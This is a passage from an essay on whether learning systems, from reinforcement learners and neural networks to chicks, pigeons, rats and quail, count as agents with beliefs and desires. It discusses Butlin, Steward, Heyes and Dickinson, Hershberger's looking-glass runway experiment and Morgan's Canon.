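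Butlin's view of "bandit" problems, in which a system must learn which of several levers gives the most reward, is harder to accept. He says that such systems are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation they face next. Yet they do learn from the consequences of what they do. A rat in a real cage has a stronger claim to agency on his account, because pressing the bar brings a pellet that the rat still has to fetch and eat. If experimenters simplified the task until the press itself was the reward, his account would give no reason to call the learner an agent. His division between agents and non-agents therefore doesn't exactly match the one between instrumental and Pavlovian learning.

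### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) says there are several forms of agency. He argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but reserves "action for reasons" for those that use a model of their environment to search forward through what might happen.

At the fork, the Q-learner has a number for turning right but no record of where the path goes. A learner with a model stores separately that the right path leads to the room and that the room has ten crumbs, and works out from these facts that it should turn right. Researchers call the first method model-free and the second model-based. Both learners turn right, but only the model-based one represents facts that count in favour of doing so.

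In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that forward search is only a demanding kind of goal-directed control, and holds that reasons must belong to the system itself. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it can combine its beliefs flexibly with different motives, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung leaves open whether weaker conditions would be enough. The paper treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world and planning.

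This dispute is partly about how much the word "reason" implies. The separate storage matters more for the question of belief and desire. The model-based learner records how things are connected separately from what is worth having, whereas the Q-learner combines both in a single number.

### A learner that only predicts

A system that runs the Rescorla-Wagner rule and freezes whenever the summed strength of the cues exceeds a threshold seems to meet Dretske's conditions, and Lockery and Stich argue that his analysis extends to Pavlovian conditioning. One of the system's states occurs when a noise sounds. After the noise has preceded several shocks, that state causes freezing. If the state hadn't correlated with the noise, it wouldn't have regularly preceded the shocks and so wouldn't have come to cause freezing.

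In blocking, the state that indicates the light gains almost no control over freezing, so on Dretske's account the learner would have a proto-belief about the noise but only an indicator of the light. This doesn't contradict Dretske, because he says only that the correlation must be part of the explanation.

Pavlovian training still differs in an important way from the rat's training with the lever. As Lockery and Stich point out, the outcome limits the response to movements that the outcome itself produces. Meat powder makes a dog salivate, so the dog comes to salivate at the bell. The training changes the timing of the dog's salivation, but the dog doesn't discover salivating as a way to get meat.

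On Butlin's account this difference is decisive. The outcome of each trial gives the Rescorla-Wagner learner the correct answer to its prediction, just as a label does for AlexNet. This fits Siegel and Allan's observation that the rule is equivalent to one for training simple networks. The rule has no term for the consequences of freezing. If freezing somehow brought on more shocks, the noise would become a better predictor of shock, so the system's predictions would improve and it would freeze more, even though freezing was harming it.

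The same is not true of Kamin's rats as whole animals, because they had also learned to press a bar for food. But blocking by itself isn't evidence of agency in Butlin's sense, because the learning it demonstrates doesn't require sensitivity to the effects of action.

### Agency as self-maintenance

An engineer can choose any reward for a reinforcement learning system, such as the score in a video game, so it is reasonable to ask whether the outcome matters to the system at all. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look for an answer in how some systems keep themselves in existence. They require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, to be a source of activity in them, and to regulate that activity by some norm.

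The first requirement excludes most machines. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts hold together, but people decide what counts as the robot and as its working well. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must produce its own boundary.

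They find it harder to say what makes a system the source of its activity. A gliding bird is the source of its activity even though the wind carries it and it steers with slight movements of its wings, so the criterion can't be that the system supplies the energy. They also doubt that statistics about which changes come first can settle the question.

They define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. A protocell, a very simple cell-like chemical system, can meet this definition, because pumping ions out through its membrane helps to preserve the protocell. They add that the definition isn't limited to living things. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, later traced agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

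Unlike the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this account explains why one outcome is better than another for the system itself. But a protocell doesn't have to learn or predict anything, so on this account agency can exist without anything like a belief.

### Steward on animals

Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, also separates agency from belief, but her examples are cockerels and squirrels. Her evidence includes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the circle to take an efficient route to its goal. Most psychologists think children don't begin to attribute beliefs until at least halfway through their second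 year. Steward infers that people have a basic idea of an agent that doesn't depend on the idea of belief. The experiment can't show which things really are agents, and she doesn't claim that it does.

Steward divides the adult idea of an agent into four parts. An agent can move at least some of its body, is a centre of some form of subjectivity, has simple mental states such as wanting, trying and perceiving, and settles for itself how some of its movements go, so that nothing beforehand made them inevitable. A cockerel may cross the yard because it wants shade, and people can say so without crediting it with a belief that shade is available. Hunger may drive an animal to look for food, but she thinks the animal decides exactly where to look.

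A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can look like an agent under a microscope. Steward excludes it because a few simple equations govern how it moves, which leaves nothing for it to settle. The same argument would exclude a system that only follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it wouldn't exclude a rat just because the rule describes some of the rat's learning. Steward thinks the concept of agency allows for artificial agents, though she suspects that agency is in fact biological.

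Steward's fourth condition is demanding. If physics fixes everything in advance, no animal meets it, and no experiment on learning could show whether one does. She acknowledges that her article doesn't establish that animals are agents in this sense.

In the table, italics mark verdicts that follow from an account's conditions but that its holders don't state themselves.

| System | Dretske | Butlin | Barandiaran and colleagues | Steward |
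|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | *no* | *no* |
| Image classifier | *yes* | no | *no* | *no* |
| Purely Pavlovian learner | *yes* | *no* | *no* | *no* |
| Game-playing reinforcement learner | *yes* | yes | *no* | *no* |
| Protocell | *no* | *no* | yes | *no* |
| Rat | yes | *yes* | *yes* | *yes, if it settles its own movements* |

The Pavlovian learner counts as an agent only under Dretske's original conditions. The image classifier also meets those conditions, so meeting them is a weak reason to call the learner an agent.

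### Can prediction alone produce agency?

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studied this question by building up a small neural network in stages. The network had 192 units and a running internal state, and its task was to predict the next values of four fluctuating signals. At first it could only predict the signals and had no way to affect them. Its activity settled into a stable pattern, with five dimensions accounting for 95 per cent of the variation, and largely returned to that pattern after a disturbance, but the network did not distinguish itself from the world.

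Ye then let the network's output change one of the signals. A control network's "actions" were random noise with similar statistics and no connection to its internal state. When Ye disconnected the actions, the first network recovered to 74.8 per cent of its baseline accuracy and the control to 57.2 per cent.

Ye next tested whether a simple decoder could detect from the network's internal state that the network had recently acted. Even after training aimed at this, the decoder identified only 12.3 per cent of such moments. With an extra input that kept a fading record of the network's actions, the figure rose to 56.5 per cent. The improvement isn't surprising, since the new input recorded what the decoder was meant to detect.

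In what Ye calls a decisive test, both networks first learned to encode whether they were acting at that moment. After the training signal stopped, accuracy stayed at 94.9 per cent in the network whose actions depended on its own state and fell to 53.9 per cent in the control. Ye concludes that such an encoding lasts only while it helps prediction. But Ye had frozen all the networks' parameters by then, so the control couldn't have unlearned anything, and its drop in accuracy needs another explanation.

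Ye concludes that prediction isn't enough. Ye found four conditions jointly sufficient for separating self from world: a persistent state, actions that affect the input, feedback about those actions, and learning to perceive before learning to act. However, Ye defines agency as the capacity to influence one's observations through one's actions. A network that can't act lacks this by definition, so the first stage could have had only one result.

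Ye measures agency by "agency gain":

agency gain = error without knowing the action − error knowing the action

Two predictors forecast the next signal, but only one receives the network's action. The gain is positive if that predictor forecasts more accurately than the other. Ye also requires its error to rise when the action is hidden from it.

A thermostat passes both tests, because someone forecasting a room's temperature does better when told that the thermostat has switched on the boiler, and worse when that information is withheld. In Ye's own results, random actions also pass the first test. Knowing the action cut the error by 98.8 per cent when the actions were random, and by 80.7 per cent after the network had learned to choose them. In the second test, hiding the action multiplied the error by about 17 after learning and left it almost unchanged before, but Ye explains that the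 untrained network's actions were close to zero during that test, so there was little to hide. Under two other training methods the network's actions became nearly constant, yet hiding them still multiplied the error by about 16 and 141 on average, figures that Ye dismisses as artefacts.

The network also did not choose its actions for any result in the world. At each step it tried four actions and took the one that made the two predictors disagree most. This shows that its actions affected its input in a way that a predictor could use. That is worth measuring, but it is much less than agency as Dretske, Butlin, Steward, or Barandiaran and colleagues use the word.

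LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) give a more general reason for caution in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They construct two kinds of controller that pass on exactly the same information, but one kind succeeds at its task and the other fails. An everyday example would be a thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room. Its effect on the temperature is as real and predictable as a correctly wired thermostat's, and agency gain would be positive for both.

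## The view that action must rest on a belief about its effect and a desire for it

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson argued that an animal's action deserves a mental explanation only if it results from a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. They built a test of animal minds on this requirement. A thermostat wired backwards would fail it, because the thermostat goes on heating a hot room without registering what the heating does. A person who wanted the room cooler, and noticed that the boiler was making it hotter, would turn the boiler off. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised the argument in 1995, and Heyes and Dickinson replied that year in "Folk Psychology Won't Go Away".

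### The argument and its two criteria

Dennett was content if talk of beliefs helped people predict behaviour. Heyes and Dickinson mean something stronger. They treat beliefs and desires as real states inside the animal that cause what it does, and they want evidence that those states are at work. In outline, their argument runs as follows:

1. A belief and a desire explain an action by showing that it was a rational thing to do. If a rat wants food and believes that pressing a bar brings food, it makes sense for the rat to press.
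2. So an action deserves this kind of explanation only if it results from an instrumental belief, which is a belief that the action causes a certain outcome, together with a desire for that outcome.
3. An action that results from these two states should change when either of them changes.
4. Some behaviour that looks purposeful doesn't pass this test. An animal may go on approaching food even when approaching drives the food away and only retreating brings it closer.
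5. Behaviour of that kind can't rest on a belief that approaching brings food.
6. Looking purposeful is therefore not enough, and nobody should give an action a mental explanation without experimental evidence about both states.

The third step gives two criteria, one for belief and one for desire. The action must depend on the animal's belief that the action causes the outcome, which an experimenter can test by changing whether it does. The action must also depend on the animal's current desire for the outcome, which an experimenter can test by making the outcome more or less attractive.

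The belief and the desire are both necessary because, as Bennett points out, neither helps to explain behaviour without the other. A rat has no reason to press a bar if it knows that pressing brings pellets but is full, or if it is starving but doesn't know what pressing does. It is also unsafe to test for one and assume the other. A rat that presses less after a large meal may simply be sluggish. If it presses less once the pellets stop coming, a habit may have weakened for lack of reward, without the rat representing that pressing brought pellets.

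The belief and the desire must also interact "in a way that rationalizes the action", according to a 2016 definition by Dickinson quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*. For example, a quiz contestant who wants the prize and believes that the next answer will win it may start to tremble. Her belief and desire cause the trembling, but they don't make it rational, because trembling won't help her win.

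The criteria apply to one action at a time, so an animal could meet them for one action without being able to reason about much else. The philosopher Susan Hurley similarly argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting that are tied to a particular setting. She still requires that the animal be able to make a mistake.

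### Chicks in a looking-glass runway

A hungry chick may walk to its food bowl because it wants food and believes that walking towards the bowl will get it there. A simpler explanation is that the sight of food makes the chick walk towards it, regardless of the result. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in ordinary surroundings, because walking towards things does bring the chick closer to them.

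Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway where walking towards food could leave a chick further from it. He taught 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup in a narrow alley. A machine tracked each chick by its shadow and moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 control chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual. For the other 20, it moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. If the cup is 10 centimetres ahead and the chick walks 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moves 20 and ends up 20 centimetres away. If the chick walks 10 centimetres in the opposite direction, the cup moves 20 and arrives beside it.

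For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, while for the rest everything they could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. Finally, Hershberger switched the machine off and gave them ten trials with a cup that stayed still.

| How far the cup moved | What moved | Trials on which the chick reached the cup | The same with a still cup |
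|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | cup and surroundings | 22% | 97% |
| Twice as far as the chick | cup alone | 35% | 100% |
| Half as far as the chick | cup and surroundings | 94% | 96% |
| Half as far as the chick | cup alone | 99% | 100% |

The experimental chicks kept chasing the cup away, day after day. Some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. The controls coped easily with a moving cup, so the movement alone was not the problem.

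One chick did master the task with everything moving, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall and shuffled sideways with its head up until a piece of glitter tape that Hershberger had fixed above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away like the others. Hershberger thinks it succeeded by keeping its eyes off the cup.

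Hershberger's own explanation differs slightly from the one that Heyes and Dickinson need. He holds that the chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs serve this intention automatically, much as a thermostat's switch serves its temperature setting. When walking has the opposite of its normal effect, the same mechanism makes the gap grow. This explanation leaves room for something like a desire for the cup. But the chick still fails the belief criterion, as Heyes and Dickinson hold, because its legs carried it towards the cup regardless of what that did to the distance. The result applies most directly to very young chicks, since Hershberger's had hardly walked anywhere before the experiment.

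### A pigeon that starts again after succeeding

Similarly, if a small disc lights up just before food arrives, pigeons begin to peck it, though pecking does nothing to bring the food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the experiment in which Brown and Jenkins discovered this. Of their 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the disc at least once in 160 trials.

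These birds might have come to believe that pecking brings food, since food did follow their pecks. An omission schedule, in which a peck cancels the food on that trial, can test this.

Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that began this arrangement by pecking steadily, because the light had always signalled food before, and got nothing. Once its pecking died out, food followed the light again, and the bird went back to pecking. It completed two such cycles in 40 trials, and they report that the pattern often continues indefinitely.

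The Rescorla-Wagner rule is enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose a learner pecks at the light whenever the light's associative strength is above 0.2. Let the strength start at 1, let k be 0.5, and let λ be 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't.

| Trial | Strength before | Pecks? | Food? | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | yes | no | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | yes | no | 0.125 |
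| 4 | 0.125 | no | yes | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.563 | yes | no | 0.281 |
| 6 | 0.281 | yes | no | 0.141 |
| 7 | 0.141 | no | yes | 0.570 |

The learner never stops pecking for good, because when it holds back, the light is followed by food again, and that pairing makes it peck. The learner is cruder than the bird, whose cycles were several times longer, but it needs no belief about pecking to behave this way.

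A learner that had beliefs about pecking and wanted food should instead hold back on trial 5. By the end of trial 4, it has pecked three times and got nothing, and held back once and got food. The food on trial 4 came without a peck, so it can only weaken a belief that pecking brings food, yet it sets off the pecking again.

That is why the restart is stronger evidence than persistence alone. A bird that never stopped pecking might never have found out that holding back brings food. This bird had held back and been fed, but it started pecking again and lost food by doing so.

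Some pigeons learn to hold back from pecking and collect most of the food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) compares two sets of experiments. In the original study, by Williams and Williams, most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a good deal of food. Sanabria and colleagues later used a slightly different procedure and found much less of this pecking.

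Lesaint and colleagues explain the variation with a computer model in which two systems score each possible act. One is model-based and learns that pecking cancels the food. The other attaches a value to the light itself, because food has followed it, and so gives going to the light a higher score. The model adds the two scores, with weights that vary from bird to bird.

In a simplified case, the first system scores pecking at −1, for the lost food, and the attraction of the light scores it at 0.6. Holding back scores 0 on both. A bird that gives the attraction a weight of 0.9 and the forecast a weight of 0.1 scores pecking at:

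0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.44

This bird will usually peck. If the weights are 0.2 for the attraction and 0.8 for the forecast, the score is −0.68 and the bird will usually not peck. Lesaint and colleagues tuned their model by hand to match the general pattern of results, so it is only one possible explanation.

If something like it is true, a pigeon can know that pecking makes it lose food and still peck. Its pecking would fail the belief criterion, because what the bird knows about pecking would be a reason not to peck. That failure wouldn't show that the bird lacks the knowledge. The criteria apply to individual actions, and an animal may meet them in some of its actions but not in others.

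### Could occasional success keep the belief alive?

Allen and Bekoff thought that the chicks and pigeons might have the belief after all. A belief can persist even if acting on it sometimes fails. Hershberger's chicks got food on about 30 per cent of trials, and perhaps that was enough to keep them believing that approaching the cup gets them food, just as people keep trying to start a car that starts only one morning in three.

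Heyes and Dickinson answer by pointing to the cycles, because what matters is when the food comes. In the worked example above, the learner settles into getting food on one trial in three, close to the figure Allen and Bekoff had in mind, but only on trials when it doesn't peck. Its overall success rate therefore can't support a belief that pecking brings food.

This answer is convincing for the pigeon but less complete for the chicks. Hershberger noticed that in the group of ten for which only the cup moved, a chick chasing the cup would sometimes snatch a beakful of food as it drew away, so approaching was occasionally rewarded.

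The same birds also provide some evidence for the other side. All but one learned, at some stage, to reach the cup reliably from the furthest starting point by heading for the glitter tape that marked where chick and cup would meet. Then, as they improved, they started turning towards the cup too soon, and their performance got worse. Hershberger attributes this to a conflict between going to the tape and going to the cup. It looks rather like the pigeon's relapse, but the stolen beakfuls mean a mistaken belief could have contributed.

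Another way to defend the pigeon's rationality is to attribute a different desire to it. Perhaps it pecks because it likes pecking lights that signal food, and doesn't regard pecking as a means to anything. Heyes and Dickinson's evidence doesn't exclude this. But this proposal has to explain why the liking fades and returns depending on how often food has recently followed the light, and the association between light and food already explains that.

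### Can a single test decide?

Allen and Bekoff also objected that nobody can test a claim about what an animal believes by itself. As with the animal that climbs a tree, an observer can always keep the claim by changing some other assumption. The philosopher W. V. Quine had made the same point about scientific hypotheses in general.

Heyes and Dickinson accept this and say that they never assumed otherwise. In 1990 they gave the example of an experimenter who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want sugar water, and finds that they work for it just as before. It would be wrong to conclude that the rats' behaviour doesn't depend on desire. Dickinson and Dawson had found that rats do adjust to being thirsty if they have previously tried the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, making rats thirsty doesn't change their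 desire for the sugar water.

Both sides accept the objection's point that a failed test never proves that an action lacks a mental cause. But this doesn't justify attributing beliefs without a test. Heyes and Dickinson worry more about that mistake than about overlooking a mental cause, because people readily describe things as purposeful, even sunflowers turning to the light and mimosa leaves responding to a touch. So they ask anyone who offers a mental explanation to say when they would reject it.

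Allen (2001) later raised a related doubt about fixing the standard in advance. In *Intentionality*, he compares the study of minds with the early study of gold. Chemists first sorted samples by density, hardness and colour. If they had treated those properties as the definition of gold, they would have prejudged questions that only later work on atomic structure could answer. He thinks researchers should likewise start by roughly sorting mental from non-mental phenomena, compare many species, and revise the categories as they learn more.

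This is good advice, and it is compatible with the two criteria, because Heyes and Dickinson say what evidence would justify a mental explanation without defining what a mind is. But the comparison with gold is a reason not to treat failing the criteria as conclusive.

### Evolution and natural surroundings

Another complaint was that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and way of life. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, explain that researchers who study animals' minds in the wild prefer conditions close to those in which natural selection shaped the behaviour. A runway in which the food moves away at twice the chick's speed is very far from those conditions.

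The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory makes history matter even more. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) illustrates it with Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. On Millikan's account, "Sarah likes lilies" is his reason because of the history of such actions. Buying lilies has cheered up people who liked them, and those past successes explain why Ashwin buys lilies now. Millikan can then identify his belief by the condition his action needs to succeed in the normal way. Someone could apply the same reasoning to the chicks. Walking towards food worked for their ancestors because it brought the food closer, so whatever state now drives the walking might count as a belief that walking towards food brings it closer. In Hershberger's runway, that belief would be false.

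Heyes and Dickinson reply that what matters is whether the individual animal's own psychological processes are rational. Evolution can fit an automatic reaction to an animal's surroundings so well that the reaction looks like the product of thought. In natural conditions, then, actions that rest on beliefs will look the same as actions that don't, and an observer can distinguish them only by arranging unusual conditions.

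They are right about method. Watching chicks walk to ordinary food bowls, for however long, wouldn't show whether the chicks believed that walking helped. Millikan's theory doesn't change this. It might explain what a chick's belief was about if the chick had one, but a state that stays the same however often the food moves away is not much like a belief.

The complaint still holds as a warning that an animal may fail a strange test because the test is strange. Hershberger had at least partly guarded against this, since the surroundings also moved for half of his control chicks.

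Butterfill thinks some purposive actions happen because they are in fact reasonable, and others because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He says that rats, dogs and infants show no sign of reflecting on their reasons. Heyes and Dickinson don't require this, so an animal could meet both of their criteria and still not act for reasons in Butterfill's more demanding sense.

### Beliefs that cause behaviour without reasoning

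Allen and Bekoff's remaining objection is the hardest to dismiss. They denied that a mental state can affect behaviour only through practical inference, which means deciding what to do from a belief and a desire. The contestant's trembling, for example, comes from a belief, but it fails both criteria because she doesn't tremble in order to get anything. Allen and Bekoff's own examples were a predator's "search image", an inner picture of the prey it is looking for, and a bee's map of its surroundings.

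Heyes and Dickinson had already conceded in 1990 that such cases may well exist, but they asked how anyone could recognise one. The contestant's trembling could also come from cold or a fever, and the trembling alone doesn't reveal the cause. Her other behaviour helps. She moves towards the stage or asks what the prize is, which makes sense if she thinks she is about to win. Heyes and Dickinson argue that the bee's map needs the same kind of support. Unless it can guide behaviour that is rational given what it represents, we can't tell whether it is a map for the bee or only for the scientist studying the bee.

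Allen and Bekoff are right that a belief could show itself only in reactions that aren't rational responses to it, but Heyes and Dickinson are right that such a reaction is no evidence of the belief. Their reply also suggests a way to find evidence, because the same inner state might underlie both an automatic reaction and a rational action. The action could then provide the evidence that the reaction doesn't.

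### What this means for a system that shows only blocking

An experimenter can't apply the belief criterion to the pause in pressing that Kamin measured, because pausing had no effect on the shock, so there was no such effect for the rat to have a belief about.

The desire criterion fails for a similar reason. Suppose that making the shock milder made the rats pause less. This would show that the reaction depends on how bad the shock is, but not that the rats paused because they wanted to avoid the shock, since pausing didn't prevent it.

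Blocking doesn't change this, because it only affects which cues come to produce the reaction. Even the imaginary learner with thousands of cues, which came closest to meeting Bennett's rule, would meet neither criterion, because Pavlovian evidence can't meet them however subtle the learning is.

For a rat, this means only that the experiment hasn't shown a belief. An experimenter could still test whether the rat's expectation guides its other actions. Suppose the rat had learned elsewhere that pressing a second bar prevents shocks. If it then pressed that bar when it heard the noise but not when it saw the blocked light, its expectation of shock would be guiding an action that makes sense for an animal expecting a shock. The blocking result would then be part of a case for belief, though the experimenter would still have to apply both criteria to the new pressing, which might be a habit.

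A system that only runs the Rescorla-Wagner rule and freezes when associative strength exceeds a threshold is different, because its workings are fully known. It does not represent the effects of freezing or represent any outcome as wanted, so it lacks instrumental beliefs and desires, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Heyes and Dickinson's method can't determine whether the system has another sort of belief, that a shock is coming, because they hold that only instrumental behaviour can provide the evidence, and this system has none. The lack of action doesn't by itself rule out such a belief, since a completely paralysed person has beliefs but can't act on them. But those beliefs would guide what the person did if the paralysis lifted, whereas an expectation in this system could guide only the freezing. Someone may still call the expectation a belief, as Dretske's account allows,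 but the system's behaviour would give them no reason to prefer that word to "association".

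## The view that association should be tried first, and the dispute over blocking

When "belief" and "association" describe an animal's behaviour equally well, many psychologists choose "association" as a matter of policy. The policy goes back to Morgan's Canon, a rule set out by the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan in the 1890s. It forbids attributing an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. According to *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, Morgan was reacting to Charles Darwin and George Romanes, who held that animal minds differ from human minds only in degree and who relied heavily on anecdotes about animals.

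Morgan restated his Canon in 1903 because readers often misunderstood it. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes his addition that the Canon does not exclude a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has it. Nobody has to explain a child's long division by conditioning, because other evidence shows that children can calculate. For a rat, it is hard to say whether such evidence exists.

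### The case for starting with association

Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, described two opposite mistakes. "Association-blindness" is the failure to consider associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour. "Simple-mindedness" is the assumption that an associative explanation is better than a more cognitive one whenever both are available. Heyes counters the first mistake by pointing out that associative learning occurs in many species and situations and does much to shape complex human behaviour.

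The best reason for trying association first is that rats almost certainly learn by association, whatever else they do, while it is still disputed whether they reason. Similarly, a doctor who hears a cough considers a cold before a rare lung disease, but will still test for the disease if the cough doesn't clear up.

Associative learning can also achieve more than people tend to expect. Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2011), in *Do Associations Explain Mental Models of Cause?*, describe how the behaviourist Clark Hull accounted for a rat that runs through a maze to food, without supposing that the rat thinks about the food on the way:

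1. Food rewards the rat's last step into the goal box, so the sight of the last stretch of the maze comes to trigger that step.
2. Because food regularly follows it, the sight of the last stretch becomes rewarding too. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement.
3. That sight now rewards the step before it, and so on back to the start.

Each step the rat takes is only a response to what is in front of it, though the rat looks as if it is heading for the food. The Q-learner at the fork passed credit back from the room with the crumbs in much the same way. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) built an associative model that learns by this kind of chaining, and report that it can learn the best possible behaviour in a wide variety of natural circumstances.

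Hull's theory is definite enough to be proved wrong, and a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik counts against it. They trained rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to the food. Hull's theory correctly implies that rats will prefer the short path and turn to the medium one when the short one is blocked. Tolman and Honzik then put the block at a point that the short and medium paths shared. According to Hull's theory, running into this block weakens only the chain for the short path, so the rat should try the medium path next. Instead, the rats were more likely to go straight to the long path, as if they understood that the block had closed both of the others.

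### What "simpler" could mean

Psychologists often defend Morgan's Canon by saying that lower explanations are simpler. In a survey reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70 per cent of researchers agreed that the Canon is important for interpreting experiments, but their written comments showed that they didn't all mean the same thing by the Canon.

If the simpler explanation is the one with fewer kinds of mental process, association has a strong claim, because its supporters hoped to need only one, the ability to associate ideas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* explains. But their opponents can make the same argument. In 2009, the psychologists Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond argued that human associative learning consists in forming and reasoning with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. Barberia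 and colleagues note that members of this group went further, suggesting that the most economical view, given the evidence from people and rats, is that all conditioning in all animals is propositional, though they wondered whether this was plausible. This view also needs only one process, but not the one that Morgan's standards favour.

It makes more sense to prefer whichever explanation has the better record of prediction, but only a particular model with its settings fixed in advance can have such a record. Neither family of explanations has one as a whole. If a rat in Tolman's maze tries the medium path after all, someone who thinks that rats reason can say that this one hadn't grasped the layout. Barberia and colleagues therefore complain that propositional theories are hard to refute unless the theorist fixes the animal's premises beforehand. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues make a similar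 point about associative theories in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. For every prediction of one associative theory, another theory, or the same theory with different settings, doesn't make that prediction or even predicts the opposite.

According to *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, researchers design low-level explanations specifically to undercut high-level ones, and many then reject the high-level explanation merely because they can't rule out the low-level one. An ingenious critic can nearly always think of another associative explanation, so under this policy the evidence for reasoning might never be good enough. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, notes that several philosophers now regard the Canon as an illegitimate way to choose between explanations. One of them, Starzak, would replace it with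 principles that all sciences share.

Heyes likewise thinks that neither Morgan nor his successors have justified the Canon, and recommends spelling out both explanations in enough detail that they make different predictions, then testing them. On this view, researchers consider association first, but finding an associative explanation only gives them a reason to look for a test and doesn't settle what the animal has learned.

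### Association as an effect and as a mechanism

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "association", which has two meanings. It can mean an effect, such as a dog salivating at a bell because bell and meat have gone together in its experience. Anyone can observe this without a theory of what happens inside the dog. It can also mean a mechanism, a link by which activating one internal state directly activates another. For many people, the thought of salt brings on the thought of pepper without any thought in between about how the two are connected.

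A link of this kind only makes one idea follow another, so it can't be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a link between the ideas of green and toucan with the thought that a certain toucan is green, which describes the bird and may be false. Yet the same experience could produce either kind of state. Suppose a father always makes dinner as soon as he gets home. His child might form a link that brings dinner to mind whenever he appears, or might learn that if he is home, dinner will come soon. In both cases the child goes to the table when he gets home.

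So a conditioning experiment shows that there is an association in the first sense, but not whether there is one in the second. The same is true of Kamin's result. His blocked rats hardly reacted to the light. This could be because they had only a weak link between light and shock, or because they had concluded that the light made no difference.

One proposal is to tell whether a state is an association or a belief by looking at what changes it. An association should change with further experience of the right kind, such as extinction, in which the cue comes repeatedly without the outcome, or counterconditioning, in which the cue comes with something of the opposite character, such as food in place of shock. Reasons should have no effect on it. For example, someone who caught a stomach virus after eating oysters may feel sick at the smell of oysters for years, even while knowing that the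 oysters didn't cause the illness. If the state is a belief, good evidence against it should be enough to change it.

By this standard, much human conditioning looks like belief. The psychologist William Brewer pointed out in 1974 that people who have learned to respond to a signal for shock will often stop as soon as the experimenter tells them there will be no more shocks. Disconnecting the electrodes is even more effective. Barberia and colleagues reply that such an announcement may work through a person's earlier experience, and that it changes the situation, which can alter a conditioned response at once. They may be right, but if words can act through associations, then responding to reasons no longer shows that a state isn't associative, though failing to respond to them would still show that it is.

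An experimenter cannot tell a rat that the shocks are over, but can give it indirect evidence about a cue, without presenting the cue, and then see whether its reaction to the cue changes.

### Quail that copy each other

The mark also assumes that a state is either associative or rational. Papineau and Heyes question this in *Rational or associative?*, using an experiment by Akins and Zentall. Quail watched another bird work a lever with its beak or its feet. Half of them saw the bird get food for doing this, and the rest saw it get nothing. When the quail later had the lever to themselves, those that had seen the bird get food tended to use the same method it had used, while the others did not.

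The watching quail seems to have reasoned that pecking got the other bird food, so pecking would get it the food it wanted. Conditioning seems unable to explain the result, because the watching quail hadn't yet done or eaten anything, so a reward had no action to strengthen. The quail could have linked the sight of pecking with the sight of a bird eating, but that link might only make it approach a pecking bird and wouldn't make it peck.

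Papineau and Heyes do find an associative explanation, though it takes a little imagination. Quail are sociable and often feed together, so the sight of another quail feeding may have become rewarding. If quail also tend to copy one another blindly, a quail that watches another peck may feel an urge to peck too. When it then sees the other bird eat, it is in effect rewarded for the urge, and afterwards the lever will make it want to peck. This explanation needs one assumption about the bird's past and another about copying. The rational explanation needs neither, but it supposes that the bird can apply what happened to another quail to itself, so counting assumptions doesn't show which explanation is simpler.

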